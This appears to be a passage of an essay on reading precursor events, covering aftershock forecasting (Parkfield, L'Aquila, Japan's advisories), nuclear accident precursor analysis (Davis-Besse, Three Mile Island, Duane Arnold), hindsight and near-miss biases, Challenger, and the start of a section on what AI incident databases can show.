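These chances are probably about double what they should be. In 1989 Reasenberg and Jones gave a 4.9% chance of an equal or larger earthquake in the first week, close to the 5.6% observed in southern California. They cited this agreement as the main reason to trust the formula for earthquakes larger than the first. But the formula already counts every earthquake of magnitude $M$ or more, and they mistakenly integrated over magnitude again, which multiplied the expected number by $1/(b \ln 10)$, or 0.48. Reasenberg (1994), in *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS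 and ENAS and APROB*, warns readers not to use the original tables and reprints a corrected one, in which the 4.9% becomes 10.1%, nearly twice the observed rate.

The corrected figure no longer matches the observations. Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2018), in *Updated California aftershock parameters*, found that Californian sequences produce fewer aftershocks on average than the 1989 values imply, probably because the original sample left out sequences with few aftershocks. Lowering $a$ from −1.67 to about −1.94 would reduce the weekly chance to 5.6%, so the problem may be the original parameter values rather than the formula.

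Sequences also differ, so the USGS starts with a range of values for $a$ and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it as aftershocks arrive. An increase of 0.3 in $a$ doubles the expected number of earthquakes at every magnitude, including larger ones. One or two days of aftershocks are usually enough for a reliable estimate, according to *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California* (Jones and Reasenberg, 1996). The method can do poorly in swarms, and when large aftershocks trigger many aftershocks of their own, because it attributes every later earthquake to the first one.

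People can also misread a correct forecast. Reasenberg describes someone who heard there was a 50% chance of a damaging aftershock in the next three weeks and concluded that those weeks would be safe. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, the USGS also published the number of aftershocks it expected each day, which seemed to confuse people less.

### Allowing for a nearby fault

The Reasenberg–Jones formula gives the same answer whether or not the earthquake is next to a major fault. Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, start from the fault instead. They call a small earthquake near it a foreshock if the fault's expected large earthquake follows, and a background earthquake otherwise. The share of foreshocks among all such earthquakes is the chance that the large one will follow:

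$$P(C \mid F \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(B)}.$$

Here $C$ is the large earthquake, $F$ is a foreshock and $B$ is a background earthquake of the same size as the foreshock. $P(F \mid C)$ is the retrospective share, which the formula turns into a forward probability.

To estimate the share of mainshocks that turn out to have had a foreshock, Agnew and Jones used the California average, which is about half for foreshocks within three days, 10 km and three units of magnitude of the mainshock. They assumed these foreshocks were spread evenly over the three units, so about one mainshock in six has a foreshock in any given unit.

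Suppose a fault has a large earthquake every 120 years on average. Foreshocks of magnitude 4.5 to 5.5 would then occur about once every 720 years. If background earthquakes of that size strike near the fault once every 10 years, there are 72 of them for each foreshock, and the chance that a new one is a foreshock is 1 in 73, or 1.4%. If they strike only once every 50 years, the chance is about 6.5%. A small earthquake is therefore more worrying on a fault where background earthquakes are rare.

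Agnew and Jones calculated how big an earthquake would have to be to raise the chance of a large one on the San Andreas Fault within three days to 1%. The threshold was magnitude 5.3 in San Gorgonio Pass, where small earthquakes are common, but only 3.6 on the Carrizo Plain, where they are rare.

The two methods can give very different estimates after the same earthquake. On 24 March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 struck near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. Michael (2012), in *Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics*, reports that the chance of a magnitude 7 within three days was 0.09% by the Reasenberg–Jones method and 4% by Agnew and Jones's. The estimates differ mainly because Agnew and Jones allow for "characteristic" earthquakes, large ones that a fault may produce more often than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts from its small ones. Michael used one model, with consistent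 inputs, to calculate the chance with and without this assumption. It was 1.3% with characteristic earthquakes and 0.035% without them, compared with 0.01% in an ordinary three-day period.

No magnitude 7 followed, but that hardly helps to choose between the estimates of 1.3% and 0.035%. Even if 1.3% were right, it would take about 230 such earthquakes to have a 95% chance that at least one would be followed by a magnitude 7.

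### The alerts at Parkfield

Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. USGS scientists predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993. Their 1987 plan set the highest alert level for an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more near where the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had begun. They estimated at least a 37% chance that the magnitude 6 would follow such an earthquake within three days.

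The USGS declared this alert in October 1992 and again in November 1993, and no magnitude 6 followed either time. Two misses in a row would happen about 40% of the time even if the 37% estimate were right, so they alone don't show that it was too high. The way scientists calculated the estimate is a stronger reason to doubt it. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, point out that the method could give probabilities above 100% for larger foreshocks. It also assumed that half of Parkfield's mainshocks would have a magnitude 5 foreshock, because two of the last four had. If Parkfield were no different from the rest of California, there would still be an 11% chance that two or more of four mainshocks would have such a foreshock.

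Using Agnew and Jones's method, Michael and Jones put the chance of the expected magnitude 6 following a magnitude 4.5 at 4%. The chance rises to 13% if forecasters count only earthquakes within a small area around the 1966 foreshock, because that removes most of the background earthquakes. But the smaller area helps only if the next sequence starts in the same place, and they preferred the 4% estimate. The magnitude 6 came in September 2004, with no notable foreshocks.

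### Haicheng, 1975

The best-known evacuation before an earthquake took place around Haicheng, in northeastern China. Small earthquakes began there on 1 February 1975, and several hundred had occurred by the morning of 4 February, the largest of about magnitude 5. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck that evening. Many people in the densely populated region were already outdoors, and about 2,000 died.

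Wang and colleagues (2006) studied declassified Chinese documents and found that events were less orderly than China had publicly described at the time. The government had issued two medium-term forecasts but no official short-term prediction. Yingkou county ordered an evacuation on the day of the earthquake, while other places left the decision to local officials or residents, so evacuation was very uneven.

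Foreshocks were the main reason for acting, but people had also reported changes in well water, ground tilt and strange animal behaviour. Cao Xianqing, who ran Yingkou's earthquake office, relied partly on an old book that said an earthquake would follow heavy autumn rain. Luck also helped limit the death toll, because many houses were single-storey with timber frames and the earthquake came early enough in the evening for most people to be awake.

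With the generic California values, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake has about a 0.1% chance of leading to one of magnitude 7.3 or more within a week. The hundreds of other foreshocks would have raised that estimate, but a forecaster using this method would still have had trouble justifying an evacuation in midwinter. An earlier burst of small earthquakes in the same province, in December 1974, had already caused false alarms.

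The approach also depended on foreshocks strong enough for people to feel. In July 1976 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake with no obvious foreshock sequence destroyed the Chinese city of Tangshan and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. Odd changes in well water or animal behavior couldn't substitute for foreshocks, because nobody had established how often such changes happen when no earthquake is coming.

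### L'Aquila, 2009

In L'Aquila, the authorities reassured people instead. Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city for months, and a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was causing alarm by predicting a strong one from radon measurements. After a magnitude 4.1 earthquake on 30 March 2009, Italy's Civil Protection Department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting the next day.

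Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were discharging energy. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine. A magnitude 6.1 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people.

A large earthquake was still unlikely when De Bernardinis spoke. The magnitude 6.1 earthquake that followed was two units larger than the shock of 30 March, and the generic formula gives a chance of about 1 in 600 of one that large within a week. Destructive earthquakes had struck the city in 1461 and 1703. If they come about once every 250 years, the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 13,000, so the danger had risen about twentyfold. The idea of discharging energy was wrong, because it would take about 1,000 earthquakes of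 magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.1.

Some families in L'Aquila habitually left their homes after a tremor. Relatives of the dead testified that the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay indoors that night. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case concerned how they had assessed the risk and what the public had heard about it, though news reports often described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake.

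In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015. Guido Bertolaso, who had headed the department, was acquitted in a separate trial in 2016.

In 2011, an international commission that the Italian government had set up after the earthquake recommended that authorities regularly publish short-term probabilities, even low ones. People would then have something to rely on besides rumours and reassurance.

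### Japan's advisories, 2024 to 2026

Japan has two advisory systems of this kind, one of which it created because of the foreshock two days before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The system for the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, came into use first. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for the trough. It put the chance of a magnitude 8-class earthquake within a week at about one in several hundred, several times the usual level. The agency based this estimate on worldwide records, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed by a magnitude 8-class earthquake nearby within seven days. Some towns closed their beaches, trains slowed down, and the prime minister cancelled a trip abroad. No magnitude 8-class earthquake occurred that week.

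The system for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku, in the north, started in December 2022 and was first used after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori at 23:15 on 8 December 2025. The agency issued an advisory at 02:00 the next morning because the earthquake met location and magnitude criteria that the government had set in advance, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8* (2025). The chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more within a week had risen from about 0.1% to about 1%.

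Prime Minister Takaichi told the public that it remained uncertain whether a large earthquake would occur. *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae on the Earthquake* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025) records the advice to check evacuation routes, secure furniture and be ready to leave at once, while carrying on with work and daily life. These precautions suit a 1% chance. At that chance, a measure that imposes the same burden whether or not the earthquake comes is worth taking only if it would prevent a loss at least 100 times as large as that burden. Keeping shoes and a bag by the door easily meets that standard, but evacuating a whole coast for a week might not.

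The advisory expired a week later without a magnitude 8 earthquake. AFP's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory week after powerful tremor* (2025) quotes an agency official, Issei Suganuma, warning that more earthquakes could still happen. The agency added that the risk was still above normal and would decline with time. A week is a convenient length for an advisory, but under the Omori law the earthquake rate continues its gradual decline after the week ends. The 2025 Kamchatka earthquake, for example, came nearly ten days after its large foreshock.

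On 20 April 2026 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku, and the agency issued a second advisory within three hours, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*. The Hutch Post reports the same rise in the chance of a larger earthquake, from 0.1% to 1%. Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) reports that the authorities lifted this advisory on 27 April. Again, no great earthquake had followed.

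It isn't entirely clear what the 1% is based on. Scientific American's *Risk of ‘megaquake’ in Japan higher after powerful earthquake strikes* says the agency calculated it from changes in stress around the Japan Trench. But AFP describes it as the general chance after any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, which would better explain why it was the same both times. A forecast for a particular earthquake would depend on its magnitude. If 5% of earthquakes lead to a larger one within a week and the b-value is 1, the chance of a magnitude 8 is 0.5% after a magnitude 7.0, 1.6% after a 7.5 and 2.5% after a 7.7. A single figure is easier to announce, but it leaves out information forecasters have, such as the first earthquake's exact magnitude.

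The April earthquake was slightly larger than the magnitude 7.5 earthquake in December, so a wide enough window would make the December earthquake its foreshock, although neither advisory counted as a success.

### Manhattan Beach, November 2026

A magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck about 3 miles off Manhattan Beach, in the Los Angeles area, on the morning of 28 November 2026. The planetary scientist Liliane Burkhard said that the USGS put the chance of a larger earthquake at around 5% (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Predicted odds For 'the Big One' as earthquakes hit California*).

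The article also reports that the sequence had not increased the likelihood of "the Big One", a major earthquake on the San Andreas Fault system. That is reasonable for the long-term forecast Burkhard cites, a 75% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in southern California in the 30 years from 2014. Spread evenly, this is about 1 in 1,100 in any week. If $b = 1$ and the local faults can produce a magnitude 7, a magnitude 5 with a 5% chance of leading to a larger earthquake has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a magnitude 7. So the weekly chance for the region might have risen by about half, while the 30-year forecast barely changed. Burkhard doubts that faults like the one that broke can produce an earthquake as large as the San Andreas can. If they can't, the weekly increase was smaller.

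Forecasters could use the aftershocks to update their estimate. With the generic California values, a magnitude 5 earthquake should have about 0.6 aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in its first day. *Los Angeles earthquake* (Silverman, 2026) reports that this one had three by Sunday, about a day later, among more than 100 aftershocks in total. Lucy Jones, who co-authored the 1989 formula, judged the sequence a little more active than average but well within the normal range. She contrasted a recent magnitude 5 near Soledad, which had hundreds of aftershocks, with a magnitude 3.9 in Commerce that had almost none.

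An active first day should raise the estimated chance of a larger earthquake, but each day without one lowers it. By the formula, the chance for the coming week drops to about an eighth of its starting value after seven days. FOX 11's *4.0 magnitude earthquake strikes near Manhattan Beach in Southern California* (2026) reports that a magnitude 4.0 struck the same area on 3 December, which was not surprising under the Omori law.

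### What one outcome says about a 1% forecast

A quiet week after an advisory is very weak evidence that the agency was wrong, though people may take it as proof. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a large earthquake and another gives 0.1%. If none follows, that outcome favours the second forecast by a factor of only 1.009, because the first gave it a 99% chance and the second 99.9%. If a large earthquake does follow, it favours the first forecast by a factor of 10. That is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that 1% was right, because the factor would be the same if the true chance were 5%.

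If a 1% forecast is correct, an average of 99 out of 100 alarms will pass without the large earthquake. There is a 37% chance that 100 such alarms in a row will all be false, and it would take about 300 in a row to give good reason to think that 1% was too high. Even if the figures in Japan's three advisories were exactly right, there was about a 98% chance that no large earthquake would follow any of them.

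Under the scoring formula that Zhuang and Sornette use, a forecaster who says 1% after an alarm, instead of always saying 0.1%, loses 0.009 units in each quiet week and gains 2.3 when a large earthquake comes. The 1% forecast scores better in the long run if a large earthquake follows more than about 1 alarm in 250.

Checking the advisories against one region's earthquake record would take centuries. When Japan's government set up the northern system, it expected to issue an advisory about once every two years. If each advisory has a 1% chance of being followed by a large earthquake, that would happen about once in 200 years. If the chance in an ordinary week is 0.1%, about ten other large earthquakes would strike in that time with no advisory in force, so even a perfectly calibrated system would miss most large earthquakes.

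Warnings of much larger earthquakes after small ones would be right less often. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reports that southern California had 15 separate sequences with at least one magnitude 4 earthquake in 2024, the most in 65 years. If officials warned of an earthquake two magnitude units larger after each sequence, and each warning had a 0.08% to 0.16% chance of being right, they would be right about once every 40 to 80 years, even at the 2024 rate.

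Forecasters therefore test such figures by combining many earthquakes. Doing so revealed the mismatch between 10.1% and 5.6% in California, which no single sequence could have shown. They can also check the same formula on ordinary aftershocks, which are common enough to test it within days.

Residents know the alarms only from their own experience. Rikuzentakata, a city on the Sanriku coast that the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed 1,000 adults after the April 2026 advisory, and 47% replied. Of those who replied, 90% thought such advisories were still necessary, although 31% had done nothing during the week. About a third had checked their emergency supplies, and a quarter had stayed ready to leave at once (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*). Yoshio Nakamura, the head of the city's disaster office, expects people to get used to advisories if nothing happens, and is watching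 whether they get into the habit of checking their preparations or of doing nothing.

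## Recognising accident precursors before the accident

An accident precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. Engineers should find precursors at a nuclear plant easier to recognise than seismologists find foreshocks. They designed the plant, so they can list what stands between a small failure and a large one, while seismologists can't inspect a fault to see how close it is to breaking. In the best-known case, an engineer recognised a precursor more than a year before the accident, but the accident still happened.

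### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the water cooling the reactor. Water and steam escaped through it, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise, concluded that the system had enough water, and stopped the pumps.

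The water level in the pressurizer was misleading because, as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer while the total amount of water in the system kept shrinking. The operators eventually noticed the leak and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again saw the level rise and cut back the cooling water. This reactor had been at 97% power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

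In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the Davis-Besse event, proposed new guidance for operators. Three months later, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the issue. In the memo *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978), Dunn calculated that Davis-Besse had lost water for 20 to 30 minutes without any being replaced, and said it was fortunate that the reactor was at low power with nearly new fuel. Dunn thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power with fuel that had been in use longer.

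Dunn also wrote a rule that would have prevented the mistake, because a high level in the pressurizer would no longer have been enough reason to stop the high-pressure pumps. Operators were to stop them only if the low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water for about ten minutes, or if the system was back at normal pressure and no hotter than normal.

The rule never reached the operators. B&W's customer-service staff worried that it could lead operators to fill the cooling system completely, which might damage it. In August 1978 the staff asked another group in the company to settle the question, but B&W still hadn't sent out new instructions when the Three Mile Island valve stuck. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks", and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

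Others had seen parts of the problem. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent B&W a report and asked how operators would respond to a rising water level and falling pressure. B&W took nine months to answer and never told its customers about the concern. James Creswell, an inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had pressed the agency for months about Davis-Besse, and met two of its commissioners six days before the accident.

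Staff at Three Mile Island might have missed the warning even if B&W had sent it. The President's Commission found that the people who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, that reports could take months to reach the training department, and that the department held one two-hour class a year on them. The owners had also learned the wrong lesson from an earlier incident at the plant. After its relief valve stuck open in 1978, they added a control-room light, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and it added to the confusion during the accident.

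Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident without a core melting, so a simple count would have been reassuring. Dunn learned more by analysing one event and asking what would have happened in a reactor at full power.

### Starting from the event

The NRC later made this kind of reasoning routine. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), a review group recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors with the methods of its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so.

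The programme relies on a written model of each plant. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Every route ends either in a safe state or in core damage. For each safeguard, a fault tree lists the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would disable it.

To analyse an event, the NRC sets the probability of every failure that actually happened to 1 and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In simplified form,

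$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) \approx \sum_{s} \prod_{j \in R_s} p_j,$$

where $s$ runs over the paths to core damage that the event left open, $R_s$ is the set of safeguards on path $s$ that still had to fail, and $p_j$ is the chance that safeguard $j$ fails, given the event and the earlier failures on the path.

Suppose that core damage requires three safeguards to fail after a disturbance, and that each fails independently one time in 100. A disturbance then has a one in a million chance of causing core damage. Given only that the first safeguard failed, the chance is one in 10,000, and this figure stays the same even if the other two went on to work.

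The assumption that safeguards fail independently is often the weak point of such a calculation, because one cause can disable several of them. If the second and third safeguards depend on the same cooling water, and the third has a 10% chance of failing when the second fails, the one in 10,000 chance becomes one in 1,000.

Sometimes nothing disturbs the plant, but inspectors find that a safeguard would not have worked if needed. The NRC then calculates how much this fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2024, for example, it found that an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had been inoperable for 96 days, and counted this as a precursor for both reactors.

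NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives these thresholds:

| Category | Chance of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

The lowest threshold for disturbances is higher at some plants, so that ordinary shutdowns in which no safety equipment is lost don't count. Most reports fall well below the threshold. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which the first screening removed 141. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and the NRC found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in an event report.

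### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a line of violent thunderstorms hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with gusts above 100 miles an hour. The wind damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor core keeps producing heat for days after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. Two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer on the cooling water for one generator, but operators opened a bypass and the generator kept running.

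NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) takes as given that the plant lost outside power, that the strainer clogged, that a diesel fire pump was out of service for maintenance, and that nobody could have restored outside power within 12 hours. The generators had worked, so the analysis assigns a probability to their failure instead.

The most likely path to core damage required both generators to fail, then both of the steam-driven pumps that could inject water without them, with no power returning within 30 minutes. After the storm, outside power was certain not to return that soon. This path had a chance of about 1 in 4,300 and made up 35% of the total. On several other paths, a steam-driven pump worked at first, but the plant's portable backup equipment failed or the operators failed to declare the emergency that would have brought it into use.

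The average estimate for all paths together was $8 \times 10^{-4}$, or 1 in 1,250. That is more than 400 times the plant's threshold for a precursor, $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and just below the level classed as "significant". Yet the safety systems kept the core cool throughout, and inspectors found no violation that was more than minor. The chance was high partly because the plant had only two emergency generators and no neighbouring reactor that could supply power.

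NRC put a 90% range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 around the estimate, and then changed some of the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,250 |
| Portable equipment ten times as likely to fail as permanent equipment | 1 in 830 |
| Generator with the clogged strainer twice as likely to stop | 1 in 670 |
| Operators five times as likely to make errors with the portable equipment | 1 in 530 |
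| No portable equipment | 1 in 130 |

The last row shows the value of pumps and generators that American plants bought after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

After a magnitude 7 earthquake, people want a forecast of whether the same sequence will lead to something larger. A precursor estimate is instead used to judge the risk from similar events in the future. The Duane Arnold core had long been safe by the time the NRC finished its analysis in March 2021, but the 1 in 1,250 estimate is useful because a similar storm may hit a similar plant. If that happened once every 20 years, it would lead to core damage about once every 25,000 years. Similarly, the Davis-Besse core was no longer in danger when Dunn wrote the memo, but the incident was a warning that the same sequence of events could begin at other reactors.

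This time the NRC shared the lesson with the industry through a webinar and *IN 2021-03* (2021), a notice to plant owners that set out the main conclusions.

### What the model can miss

The programme can only calculate paths that someone has written down. At Duane Arnold, the standard model did not include the strainer bypass or the use of the fire pump to cool the reactor after a total loss of power. The NRC added both after the storm and made about a dozen other changes. The changes made the model more realistic, but analysts chose them knowing what had happened, and some rested on judgement, such as the assumed 10% chance that operators would fail to connect the fire pump.

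In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise two general objections to such calculations. They argue that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the tiny result, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The first objection has less force here, because the NRC starts from failures that have occurred and publishes the result when it is large. The second is harder to answer, because the event tree has no branch for a harmful interaction that nobody has thought of.

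Analysts can't treat damage as a precursor until someone finds it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about 1 cm thick to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years by then. The NRC eventually estimated that this and other faults at the plant had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

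The estimates are also hard to check against experience. From June 1981 to 2002, the NRC lists eleven significant precursors, each with an estimated chance of meltdown between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. These estimates add up to 0.042 expected meltdowns, and none occurred. But if the true chances were ten times higher, there would still have been about a 65% chance of no meltdown. Starting the count in 1981 also leaves out Three Mile Island, which isn't on the NRC's list of precursors because its core melted. The NRC can test parts of its model, since generators and valves fail often enough to count, but meltdowns are too rare to test the whole model.

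Despite these limits, the calculation shows which events deserve attention. The programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and NRC attributes about 65% of their total risk to two losses of outside power, including the one at Duane Arnold. Counting precursors would have given those two events the same weight as each of the others.

### Heinrich's triangle

A much older way of reading small failures is to count them. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that they could estimate the risk of a disaster from the number of minor accidents, and lower that risk by preventing minor accidents.

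Heinrich's triangle resembles the Gutenberg–Richter law, which also gives a ratio of small events to large ones. That law works because small and large earthquakes come from the same process, and seismologists can measure the law's slope for each region. Heinrich's figures were for similar accidents. A worker who slips on an oily floor may be unhurt, bruised or killed, and a cleaner floor prevents all three outcomes, but the floor's condition doesn't help predict whether a tank will explode.

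Later evidence doesn't support a fixed ratio. Frank Bird's 1969 study of about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies found a different ratio, with 10 minor injuries and 600 incidents without injury or damage for each serious injury. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, could not find Heinrich's original data. Manuele also cited American insurance figures for 1999 to 2003, when the rate of the cheapest injury claims fell by 34% but the rate of the most expensive fell by only 7%. If the ratio were fixed, both rates would have fallen by the same percentage.

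Minor injuries can still carry some information. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years and found that those with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death, perhaps because a badly run site may be dangerous in many ways at once. But this is a difference in odds between sites in one industry, and it gives managers elsewhere no ratio to apply.

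The two kinds of risk can differ greatly, as they did at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spilled out through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

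Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains. Suppose a refinery has 20 of these a year and a 1 in 100 chance each year of a major explosion. Better boots and handrails could halve the injuries without changing the chance of an explosion. In 99 years out of 100 there would be no explosion, and the injury record would not show the risk of one.

Texas City did have precursors of the right kind. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and that operators had often filled the tower above the range of its level gauge during start-ups. Few of these events hurt anyone, so they barely affected the injury rate. Someone with a diagram of the steps leading to an explosion would have seen that most of those steps had already happened in these events.

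### Knowing how the story ends

This is easy to say after the explosion. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) tested how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four outcomes from the account alone. Participants who had not been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Other groups were told that a different outcome had occurred, and they rated that outcome as more likely too.

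Being told that an outcome had happened made it seem more foreseeable, whether or not it really had. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told the outcome to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it as more likely than did people who hadn't been told, and they seemed unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as Three Mile Island and Challenger, the risks were well known beforehand and organisations failed to act on them. Dunn's memo supports the claim that the risks were known, because it dates from before the accident and hindsight can't have changed its wording. But accident inquiries start from disasters, so they find the retrospective share, which is how often disasters were preceded by warnings. B&W's managers needed the forward probability, which is how likely a warning was to be followed by a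 disaster. That depends on how many equally worried memos they received about problems that came to nothing, and nobody seems to have counted those.

A reader in 1978 could still have judged the memo on its content. It described a mistake operators had already made, explained why they would probably make it again, and proposed a simple correction. A manager could see that new instructions were worth sending without knowing the precise chance of a meltdown.

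### Near misses that reassure

Hindsight makes a disaster look predictable, but a lucky escape can make the danger easier to overlook. In one experiment in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a problem that only luck kept from causing a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

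In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Some learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed. This group was more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same figure for the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a risk feel smaller even when people's estimate of its probability hasn't changed.

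Past success is usually only weak evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the first 24 flights still had a 79% chance of all succeeding. That run of successes was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

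The shuttle also had a visible precursor. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. Engineers found erosion on a ring after the second flight, in 1981, and again after later flights. The shuttle survived each time, and NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to treat some erosion as acceptable. When gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

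The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies show the same drift, and they stress that it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. But the burden of proof had shifted by then, so engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

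The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold would stiffen the rings and recommended waiting. The forecast was below freezing, and no shuttle had launched with its joints colder than 12°C. Managers pointed out that rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cool ones, and the engineers couldn't show a clear link between temperature and damage.

They had compared damaged flights only with one another. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, seven of which had damage in these joints. All four flights launched below 18°C had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged. Including the 16 undamaged flights, all launched in warmer weather, would have revealed the pattern, and NASA already had the records.

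## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

NASA had records of undamaged flights as well as damaged ones. Public records of AI incidents consist mostly of failures, and nobody knows how many similar uses went well or how many similar failures went unreported.

To forecast a larger earthquake, seismologists need a catalogue that is complete above a known magnitude, a scale for measuring size, a rate steady enough to estimate, and a law that links one earthquake to the next. AI incident databases meet none of these requirements. California's records of self-driving cars are a partial exception, and comparing them with a public database shows how much the database leaves out.

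### What goes into the databases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects news stories and other public documents about harm from AI. Human editors review each submission. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this review improves the records but is slow, and coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

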